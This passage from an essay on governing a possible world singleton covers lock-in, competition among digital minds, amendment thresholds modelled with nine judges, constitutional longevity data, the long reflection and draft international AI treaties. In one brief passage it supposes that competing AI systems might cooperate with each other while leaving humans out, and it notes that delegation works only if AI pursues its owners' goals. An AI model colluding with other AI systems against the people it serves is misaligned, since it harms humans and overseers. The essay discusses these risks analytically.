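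MacAskill accepts that some intervention is necessary. He argues that faster growth does not make a society morally superior, and that without any intervention, cultural evolution would decide how the future goes. In what he calls the lock-in paradox, people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that competition may make values converge in the long run, but that they will probably converge much faster if a central power regulates it. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they already believe they know the best values and fear those values would lose. His warning applies most to a regulator who judges ways of life by their content. A ceiling based only on size would give officials less room to favour their own beliefs, though they would still choose where to set it.

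### What competition might eliminate

Differences in growth would matter much sooner if people could copy themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways competition among digital minds could eliminate most of what people value while the economy kept growing.

In one scenario, people have uploaded their minds into computers, and engineers can separate a mind into its functions. An upload who needs to do arithmetic or negotiate a contract can hire a standard module that does it better. Uploads who replace more of their minds this way earn more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, and perhaps nobody who is conscious.

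In the other, minds remain conscious but have no time for play, love, art or jokes. People enjoy these things because doing them helped their ancestors survive and have children. They may not help in a digital economy, where a worker who never wanted a day off could earn more and pay for more copies of itself. After many rounds of copying, almost all workers might be like this one.

Bostrom calls agents who still care about such pleasures "eudaemonic". If they compete on equal terms with agents who care only about multiplying, every hour they spend on music puts them further behind. A single country could tax the tireless workers and subsidise the musicians, but tireless workers elsewhere would then outgrow the whole country. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could change which traits help an agent to reproduce, which Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function. Suppose tireless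 workers multiply by 5 per cent a year and musicians by 4 per cent. If the singleton transferred enough income for both to grow at 4.5 per cent, neither would displace the other, though the economy might grow more slowly.

These scenarios depend on uploading being possible and on free time bringing no economic advantage. The second assumption is doubtful, because play sometimes leads to inventions, and workers who like each other may cooperate better. In his 2005 note, Bostrom makes the weaker claim that nobody has a firm reason to suppose evolution will always push in desirable directions. This is much easier to accept, and it is enough to show that a singleton shouldn't assume that whatever wins a fair competition deserves to win. Still, whoever reshapes the fitness function has to decide which traits to help, and many rulers in 1700 would have chosen piety and obedience.

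### Separating competition from deliberation

The top level could avoid some of these choices if it stopped competition from influencing what people come to value. Paul Christiano proposes this as a general aim. He distinguishes deliberation, which means thinking about what one wants, learning from others and settling disagreements, from competition, which covers activities such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. At present, each affects the other. For example, a politician who has spent twenty years winning elections may no longer hold the beliefs that first led her to run.

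Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who each hand their competition over to AI systems. The systems earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe, while Alice and Bob take as long as they need to decide what they want. They then tell the systems how to use what they have gained. Pausing the competition would also give them time to think, but it would mean halting even economic growth that might give one of them an edge. Delegating works only if the AI systems pursue their owners' goals.

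A singleton could make the separation easier to maintain by guaranteeing that no contest affected anyone's safety or basic share of resources. For example, two provinces might compete hard for trade while each kept the same claim to unsettled space, however much it earned. Persuasion would be harder to regulate, because the conversations people need in order to deliberate also let them manipulate each other.

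Christiano also worries that ending competition would remove a check on bad thinking. A community whose members reason badly usually loses influence to others, but if its share were guaranteed, it could devote vast resources to projects that made no sense. He would therefore keep some safe competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He asked whether human deliberation had succeeded only because of competition. He argued that the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up with richer societies. Without that pressure, standards of evidence might drift as fashions do. He thought that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest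 people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Christiano saw little empirical support for permanent decline, and Dai agreed that direct evidence would be hard to find. Neither estimate comes from data, but Dai's question matters a great deal for a singleton, which would have removed the threat of conquest everywhere.

Competition might continue to shape values even if everyone tried to prevent it. Anyone who copies a mind or founds a colony has to decide how carefully to check that the successor will share their goals. Suppose two equally large groups of settlers could each grow by 5 per cent a year, but one spends a tenth of its effort on these checks and grows by only 4.5 per cent. After about 920 years, 99 per cent of settlers would descend from the group that cared less about what its successors wanted. A singleton could require everyone to make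 the same checks, but it would then be deciding how much values could change.

### Whether rivals would develop good values

Bostrom's scenarios assume that competition gradually eliminates everything that does not help an agent multiply. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge doubted that this usually happens. Plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, its competitors gain more from evolving ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage. This process, called frequency-dependent selection, would have the same effect as the last rule in the table, without an authority to impose it.

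Millidge argues that human values also came from competition. Groups whose members helped each other had an advantage over people who fought alone, and anger at cheats kept cooperation going. He thinks many competing AI systems might develop similar values, but only if they had roughly equal power, gained from dealing with each other, communicated well and remembered who had cheated. Cheating would also have to remain possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. And the systems would have to lack the intelligence to calculate in every case whether stealing would benefit them, because otherwise they would have no use for a general rule against it.

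Millidge points out that a single agent with all the power would fail his condition of equality, because nobody could hold it in check. But the agents below a singleton could meet all of his conditions, especially if the ground rules prevented any of them from becoming much stronger than the rest. A public record of broken agreements would also help.

One commenter on the published transcript objected that cooperation for the sake of advantage is not friendship, since such an ally will turn on you as soon as it benefits from doing so. Another noted that humans, who evolved to be kind to each other, have treated other animals very badly. Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, and that AI systems might cooperate with each other without including humans. So a singleton that relied on competition alone might preserve many kinds of society but lose the ones people would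 want to live in.

### When variety keeps the future open

Conflict at the lower level reduces the risk of lock-in only if different ways of life survive it. Besides victory by one side, Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes a world in which communities seal their borders against foreign influence and each locks in its own values, and another in which communities lose their identities and no new ones can form. He thinks borders should be open enough for people to move and for moral progress to spread, but closed enough to prevent a hostile takeover. That balance is hard to find, because a border that keeps out propaganda may also keep out news of a better way to live. Variety alone is not enough, because the subjects of a thousand different sealed dictatorships would have no more chance of changing anything than the subjects of one.

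Ways of life that lose must also be able to recover. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 5 per cent chance per century of dying out. If none can come back, about six will be left on average after 1,000 years, and fewer than one after 5,000. But if each lost way of life has a 20 per cent chance per century of being founded again, about eight of the ten will exist at any time, as long as those chances stay the same. The top level could make recovery more likely by keeping archives and setting aside land for new communities. It would also have to forbid winners from killing the losers or buying up everything the losers need to start again. Some losses would still be permanent, because a language or a craft can be very hard to revive once the last person who knew it has died.

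People must also be able to change the ground rules in response to what they learn. Suppose the ground rules forbid AI teachers, and a province with an exemption finds that its children do better with them. If nobody can amend the rule, children elsewhere will never benefit.

Without the exemption, nobody would have discovered the mistake. When a rule binds every province, there is no province without the rule for comparison, so a top level that wanted to learn would have to suspend some of its own rules in a few places. It could safely do this with a rule about schools, but not with a ban on engineered viruses, because one failed trial might kill people in every province. For rules of that kind, it would have to rely on argument, simulations and near misses.

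## How could such an order remain correctable?

A mistaken ground rule can be corrected only if somebody has the power to change it, but anyone with that power can also amend the rules to jail critics or cancel the next election. If amendment is easy, a faction that controls the top level for a few years may rewrite the rules in its own favour. Making amendment hard enough to stop the faction may also stop people who have good evidence that a rule does harm.

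Forethought suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, the machines that enforce the ground rules might accept any amendment that passed a proper vote and ignore orders from generals or hackers. Building such machines might take some techniques that could also lock in a particular creed, so the designers would have to leave out anything that prevented moral progress.

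The vote then becomes the obvious target for capture. Somebody has to decide who may vote, who counts the votes and what voters may read beforehand. The machines would enforce a rigged result just as they would an honest one.

### Nine judges

Suppose nine judges vote on every proposed amendment. Each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the amendment is good or bad, and the judges make their mistakes independently. If an amendment needs k votes, the chance that a good one passes is the sum, for every i from k to 9, of

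C(9, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(9−i)

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of nine. For a bad amendment, 0.7 and 0.3 change places. The last column of the table shows what happens if a faction keeps trying.

| Votes needed | Good amendments that pass | Bad amendments that pass | Chance that at least one of 100 bad proposals passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% | 92% |
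| 7 | 46% | 0.4% | 35% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to seven blocks most of the bad amendments that would have passed, but it also blocks about half of the good ones. Over 100 bad proposals, the chance that at least one passes is still about 35 per cent. The judges could repeal it later, but a repeal also needs seven votes, so each attempt would have only a 46 per cent chance of success. If the bad amendment lets the faction appoint the judges, they may never make an honest attempt to repeal it.

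These figures hold only if the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose all nine rely on the same adviser, who misleads them about one bad amendment in a hundred. At least 1 per cent of bad amendments then pass, more than twice as many as pass through independent mistakes under the seven-vote rule, and requiring unanimity would not stop them. Over 100 bad amendments, the chance that at least one passes is at least 63 per cent. If the nine always vote alike, they are no better than one judge, and 30 per cent of bad amendments pass whatever the threshold.

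The same limit would apply if an institution tried to prevent value drift by taking a majority vote among many AI systems, as Forethought suggests. Choosing judges with different training and sources of information may therefore protect an order better than requiring two more votes.

### How long constitutions last

Countries have faced this trade-off hundreds of times. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers almost every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It counts 792 constitutional systems, of which states had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. It calls a change an amendment if it follows the constitution's own procedure and a replacement otherwise. It estimates that half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years and that 19 per cent reach the age of 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), puts the median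 lifespan at 19 years.

According to the book extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a constitution's yearly risk of ending peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen, then falls until age fifty. That peak looks too low, since even a constant risk of 27 in 1,000 would leave half the constitutions in force after 25 years. The 2007 paper also found two peaks, at about ages ten and thirty-five. In both versions, the risk is lower by about age fifty than at its peak.

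The most relevant finding is that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. In the 2007 estimates, a constitution that is relatively easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is relatively hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues argue that a president who wants more power than the constitution allows will amend it if that is easy, and may otherwise get rid of it. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia persuaded legislators to lift similar limits, and those constitutions stayed in force.

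But the data measure how long constitutions last, not how well people use them to correct mistakes. A constitution that survives because presidents can amend away their term limits has failed to restrain them. Countries with less bitter politics may also be more willing to adopt easy amendment rules, in which case the rules would explain only part of why their constitutions last. Defeat in war and new constitutions in neighbouring countries both made replacement more likely. A singleton's world constitution would face neither, so it might last much longer, along with any mistakes in it.

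Scholars also disagree about how much the formal rule matters. Ginsburg and Melton argued in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that habits matter more, because how often a country amended its previous constitution predicts change in the current one better than the amendment rule does. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* disputes this with evidence from 103 democracies. Its measure of strictness combines the number of bodies that must approve an amendment and the majority required in each. Strict rules led to fewer or less important amendments, while easy rules allowed many amendments but did not always produce them.

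The two findings are partly compatible, because habits could explain why countries with equally easy amendment rules behave so differently. A new world order would have no earlier constitution to inherit such habits from. If machines enforced its amendment rule to the letter, nobody could use a generous court ruling to get round a strict threshold, as countries sometimes do now. Its formal rule would therefore probably matter more than a national one does.

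### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports that 17 per cent of constitutions from 1789 to 1944 contained such a clause, compared with 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. Courts in India, Brazil and some other countries can strike down an amendment that violates a protected principle.

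This seems paradoxical, since amendments are meant to change the constitution. Roznai resolves the paradox by distinguishing two powers. No earlier law restricts the people's original power to found a constitution. A legislature amends the constitution using a secondary power that the people have delegated to it, so it may not destroy the foundations of its own authority. On this view, a parliament may rewrite the tax clauses but may not abolish elections.

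The theory is harder to apply to a singleton. If the people of a country come to reject an unamendable clause, they can found a new constitution, by revolution if necessary. The French constitution of 1791 banned amendments for ten years, but revolutionaries overthrew the monarchy in 1792 and the constitution fell with it. A singleton that could put down every revolt would remove this last resort, so an unamendable clause would bind people far more tightly than any national clause has.

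An unamendable clause can also fail to stop the people it was meant to restrain. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, describes the Honduran constitution of 1982, which limited presidents to a single four-year term, made the limit unamendable and removed from office anyone who tried to change it. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. Opponents said he wanted to stay in power, which he never admitted. Soldiers flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress declared his office forfeited, although the constitution gave it no power to remove him. In 2012 Congress illegally replaced four of the five judges on the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court. The new chamber struck down the term limit in 2015, at the request of a former president and fifteen legislators from the ruling party.

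So the clause helped to justify a coup against one president, then lost its force as soon as a different group controlled the court. A court can also use such limits well. Landau cites Colombia, where judges in 2010 stopped President Álvaro Uribe from holding a referendum that would have let him run for a third consecutive term. How well entrenchment works therefore depends on the independence of whoever interprets the text. A singleton would have most reason to entrench the rules that make correction possible, such as regular elections and free speech. But Honduras's term limit was a rule of that kind, and it still contributed to a crisis.

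### Dividing and narrowing the top level

A top level could make capture harder by dividing its powers, so that one body writes the ground rules, another commands the enforcers and a third decides disputes. A faction would then have to control several bodies at once.

Suppose two panels of nine judges must each approve an amendment by at least five votes. Good amendments then pass 81 per cent of the time, much more often than if a single panel of nine needed seven votes, and bad ones pass about 1 per cent of the time. Most of this improvement comes from consulting more judges. A single panel of eighteen that needed eleven votes would do slightly better, passing 86 per cent of good amendments and 0.6 per cent of bad ones. The advantage of two panels is that different people can appoint them, so a faction that packs one still has to win over the other.

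Dividing the top authority among several bodies makes reforms easier to block, and the bodies may disagree about which of them has the last word, as Americans did over secession. If each body commanded some of the enforcers, that dispute could become a war within the top level, and the order would no longer be a singleton. The enforcers would therefore need to know in advance whose decision to follow.

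The top level could also handle only a short list of matters, such as weapons of mass destruction and wars likely to lead to their use. A mistake about anything else would stay inside one province, and the other provinces could learn from it. But a list written in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons. Officials who want to fill such a gap may interpret the list's terms more and more broadly, until "weapon" covers any computer that could run a harmful program.

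One remedy is to make adding powers harder than removing them. If adding a power took seven of the nine votes and removing one took five, only 0.4 per cent of unjustified new powers would pass, while 90 per cent of useful repeals would. But 10 per cent of foolish repeals would also pass, which would be far too many if one of them ended the ban on engineered viruses. It would be safer to set the threshold by how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

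### Expiry dates, stages and delays

Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years. With an expiry date, a rule ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. Suppose an order lapses every twenty years unless five of the nine judges renew it. A bad order would have only a 1 per cent chance of surviving two renewals, but the judges would also sometimes end a good order by mistake, so it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

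Expiry suits rules that people could do without for a while, such as emergency powers of arrest, but not a ban on engineered viruses, because even one day without the ban might allow a catastrophe. The top level could keep such a ban in force and set fixed terms for the officials who enforce it. This would give voters a regular chance to replace bad enforcers, though it would not correct a ban that was too broad.

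Staged commitment means starting with an order that can last only a short time and extending it as people learn more. Forethought points out that the founders would not have to choose at the start which values to make permanent. But each stage may make the next one harder to refuse, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Forethought notes that lock-in might happen at no sharp point, so people who meant to object later might find they had missed their chance.

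To keep refusal possible, each stage could end automatically unless a new vote extended it. The order would also have to avoid acquiring the means to outlast its mandate. For example, a world government with a thirty-year mandate should not own an army of machines that could keep it in power long after that. This limit would be hard to respect if the government needed such an army to carry out its mandate.

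Norway's constitution is fairly easy to amend, but only after a delay. Legislators must propose an amendment soon after one general election and cannot vote on it until after the next, so voters can remove them before the vote. According to The Local, Ginsburg and Melton argue in a paper that the constitution survived for 200 years because it is easy to change. Only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions had lasted a century.

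Delay is most useful before acts that nobody can undo, such as launching ships to found independent colonies. It gives people time to find mistakes, and a temporary majority may lose power before it can act. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the top level had to hold two elections before it could respond to a new virus, most of the damage might be done before it acted. Somebody would also have to decide which acts were irreversible, and a faction could apply the label to anything its rivals wanted to do.

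### Leaving and dissenting

The right to leave a community helps expose bad local rules but not bad ground rules. A right to leave the whole order would be a stronger check, because the top authority would have more reason to listen to provinces it could lose. But a province that left could then build the weapons that the order exists to prevent. Large provinces could also get their way by threatening to leave, while small ones could not. Exempting a province from particular rules, as in the example of AI teachers, would be safer.

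People who stay need protection when they say that a ground rule is wrong, or the top level may hear only from officials who depend on it. An order could guarantee its critics access to records and the right to put amendments to a vote, but bad proposals could then return repeatedly. Cutting the number of votes that critics could force on bad proposals from 100 to ten would lower the chance that at least one passes under the seven-vote rule from 35 per cent to 4. It therefore seems reasonable to limit how often a rejected proposal may return to a vote, but not how often people may argue for it, since that would protect the ground rule from the evidence against it.

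### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then spend a long time considering what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period of deliberation the long reflection. MacAskill supports a similar period in *What We Owe the Future*. A singleton could protect it by preventing wars and stopping anyone from claiming the stars while the discussion went on.

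The usual objection is that whoever runs the reflection will shape its result. This could happen even if everyone voted honestly. Suppose three groups of equal size must decide whether to settle distant stars, keep them as nature reserves or use them only for science. The table shows their preferences.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reserves | Settlement | Science |
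| B | Settlement | Science | Reserves |
| C | Science | Reserves | Settlement |

In a vote between two options, reserves beat settlement, settlement beats science, and science beats reserves, each time by two groups to one. An organiser can therefore get the result they prefer, without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which two options are voted on first. An organiser who wants reserves can start with settlement against science. Settlement wins and then loses to reserves. An organiser who wants science can start with reserves against settlement, because reserves will win and then lose to science.

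The organisers of a long reflection would also have to decide who takes part, which experts address the participants and when the discussion has gone on long enough. Forethought points out that a small group in power could gradually become surer of its values over hundreds of years, as humanity as a whole might. Those in charge might also enjoy their position and keep finding reasons why the reflection was not yet complete.

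One safeguard would be to hold several reflections in different regions, under organisers chosen by different groups. If they reached the same conclusion, it would be less likely that any one organiser had produced it, and if they disagreed, people would at least know that the question was still open. Even so, no caretaker could be completely neutral. For example, it would have to forbid conquest while people reflected, so a creed that valued conquest would lose out from the first day.

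### Current plans to limit AI

Some recent proposals for international control of AI would create a provisional order for a single technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The treaty would stop everyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they could do so safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit on training and asks how states should end it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill writes that two countries might want an AI-enforced treaty even if it did not last indefinitely.

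| Proposal | What it centralises | What it leaves to states | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on AI training and some AI research, and tracking of AI chips | Armies, borders, most trade and the use of current AI | When states can develop more powerful AI safely |
| Finke | A ceiling on the computing power for training an AI | Most other matters, including work on better data and algorithms | In steps, on conditions that a new organisation sets after a fixed period |
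| *Persistent Path-Dependence* | Enforcement of one treaty by both countries' military and police AIs | Whatever the treaty does not cover | On terms that the treaty sets, or never |

The first two plans would not create a singleton, since no authority could overrule the United States or China. The third might come close if the treaty covered enough.

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Some well-known models of 2025 had used four or five times as many. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China could each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other. The coalition could impose sanctions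 on a country that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt its projects.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by a council that would begin with only the United States and China. They want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. It could move the training thresholds after the agreement took effect. But other countries would have to obey limits they could not amend, and if the two powers had to agree on every change, either could keep a mistaken limit in place. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more.

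The ban on research could make outdated limits especially hard to correct. Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover only work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If officials drew it too widely, they might stop the experiments that could show the limits were no longer necessary.

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose and should end. Most instead set out what happens when one state wants to leave. A fixed end date for limits on AI companies would be clear, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could prepare to expand immediately afterward, and everyone with an interest in the decision would know when to lobby. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring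 more about unemployment.

Finke recommends combining the two. The states would set up an organisation at the start, and after a fixed period it would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on how quickly a country outside the agreement might catch up, since the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months.

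A right to withdraw at such short notice makes the agreement unlikely to lock in a mistake, but also weak. Finke deliberately assumes that the members cannot halt each other's AI development, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly damages its own reputation. Some other proposals would give states keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any state could stop the others. That would make cheating harder, but a state could also withhold its key to extract concessions on something else.

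The new organisation would face the same pressures as the organisers of a long reflection. Finke expects AI companies to work hard to satisfy the conditions, whatever their purpose, and warns that others might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe. Creating the organisation at the start would give its staff years to study the problem before deciding, but both sides could use that time to influence who worked there.
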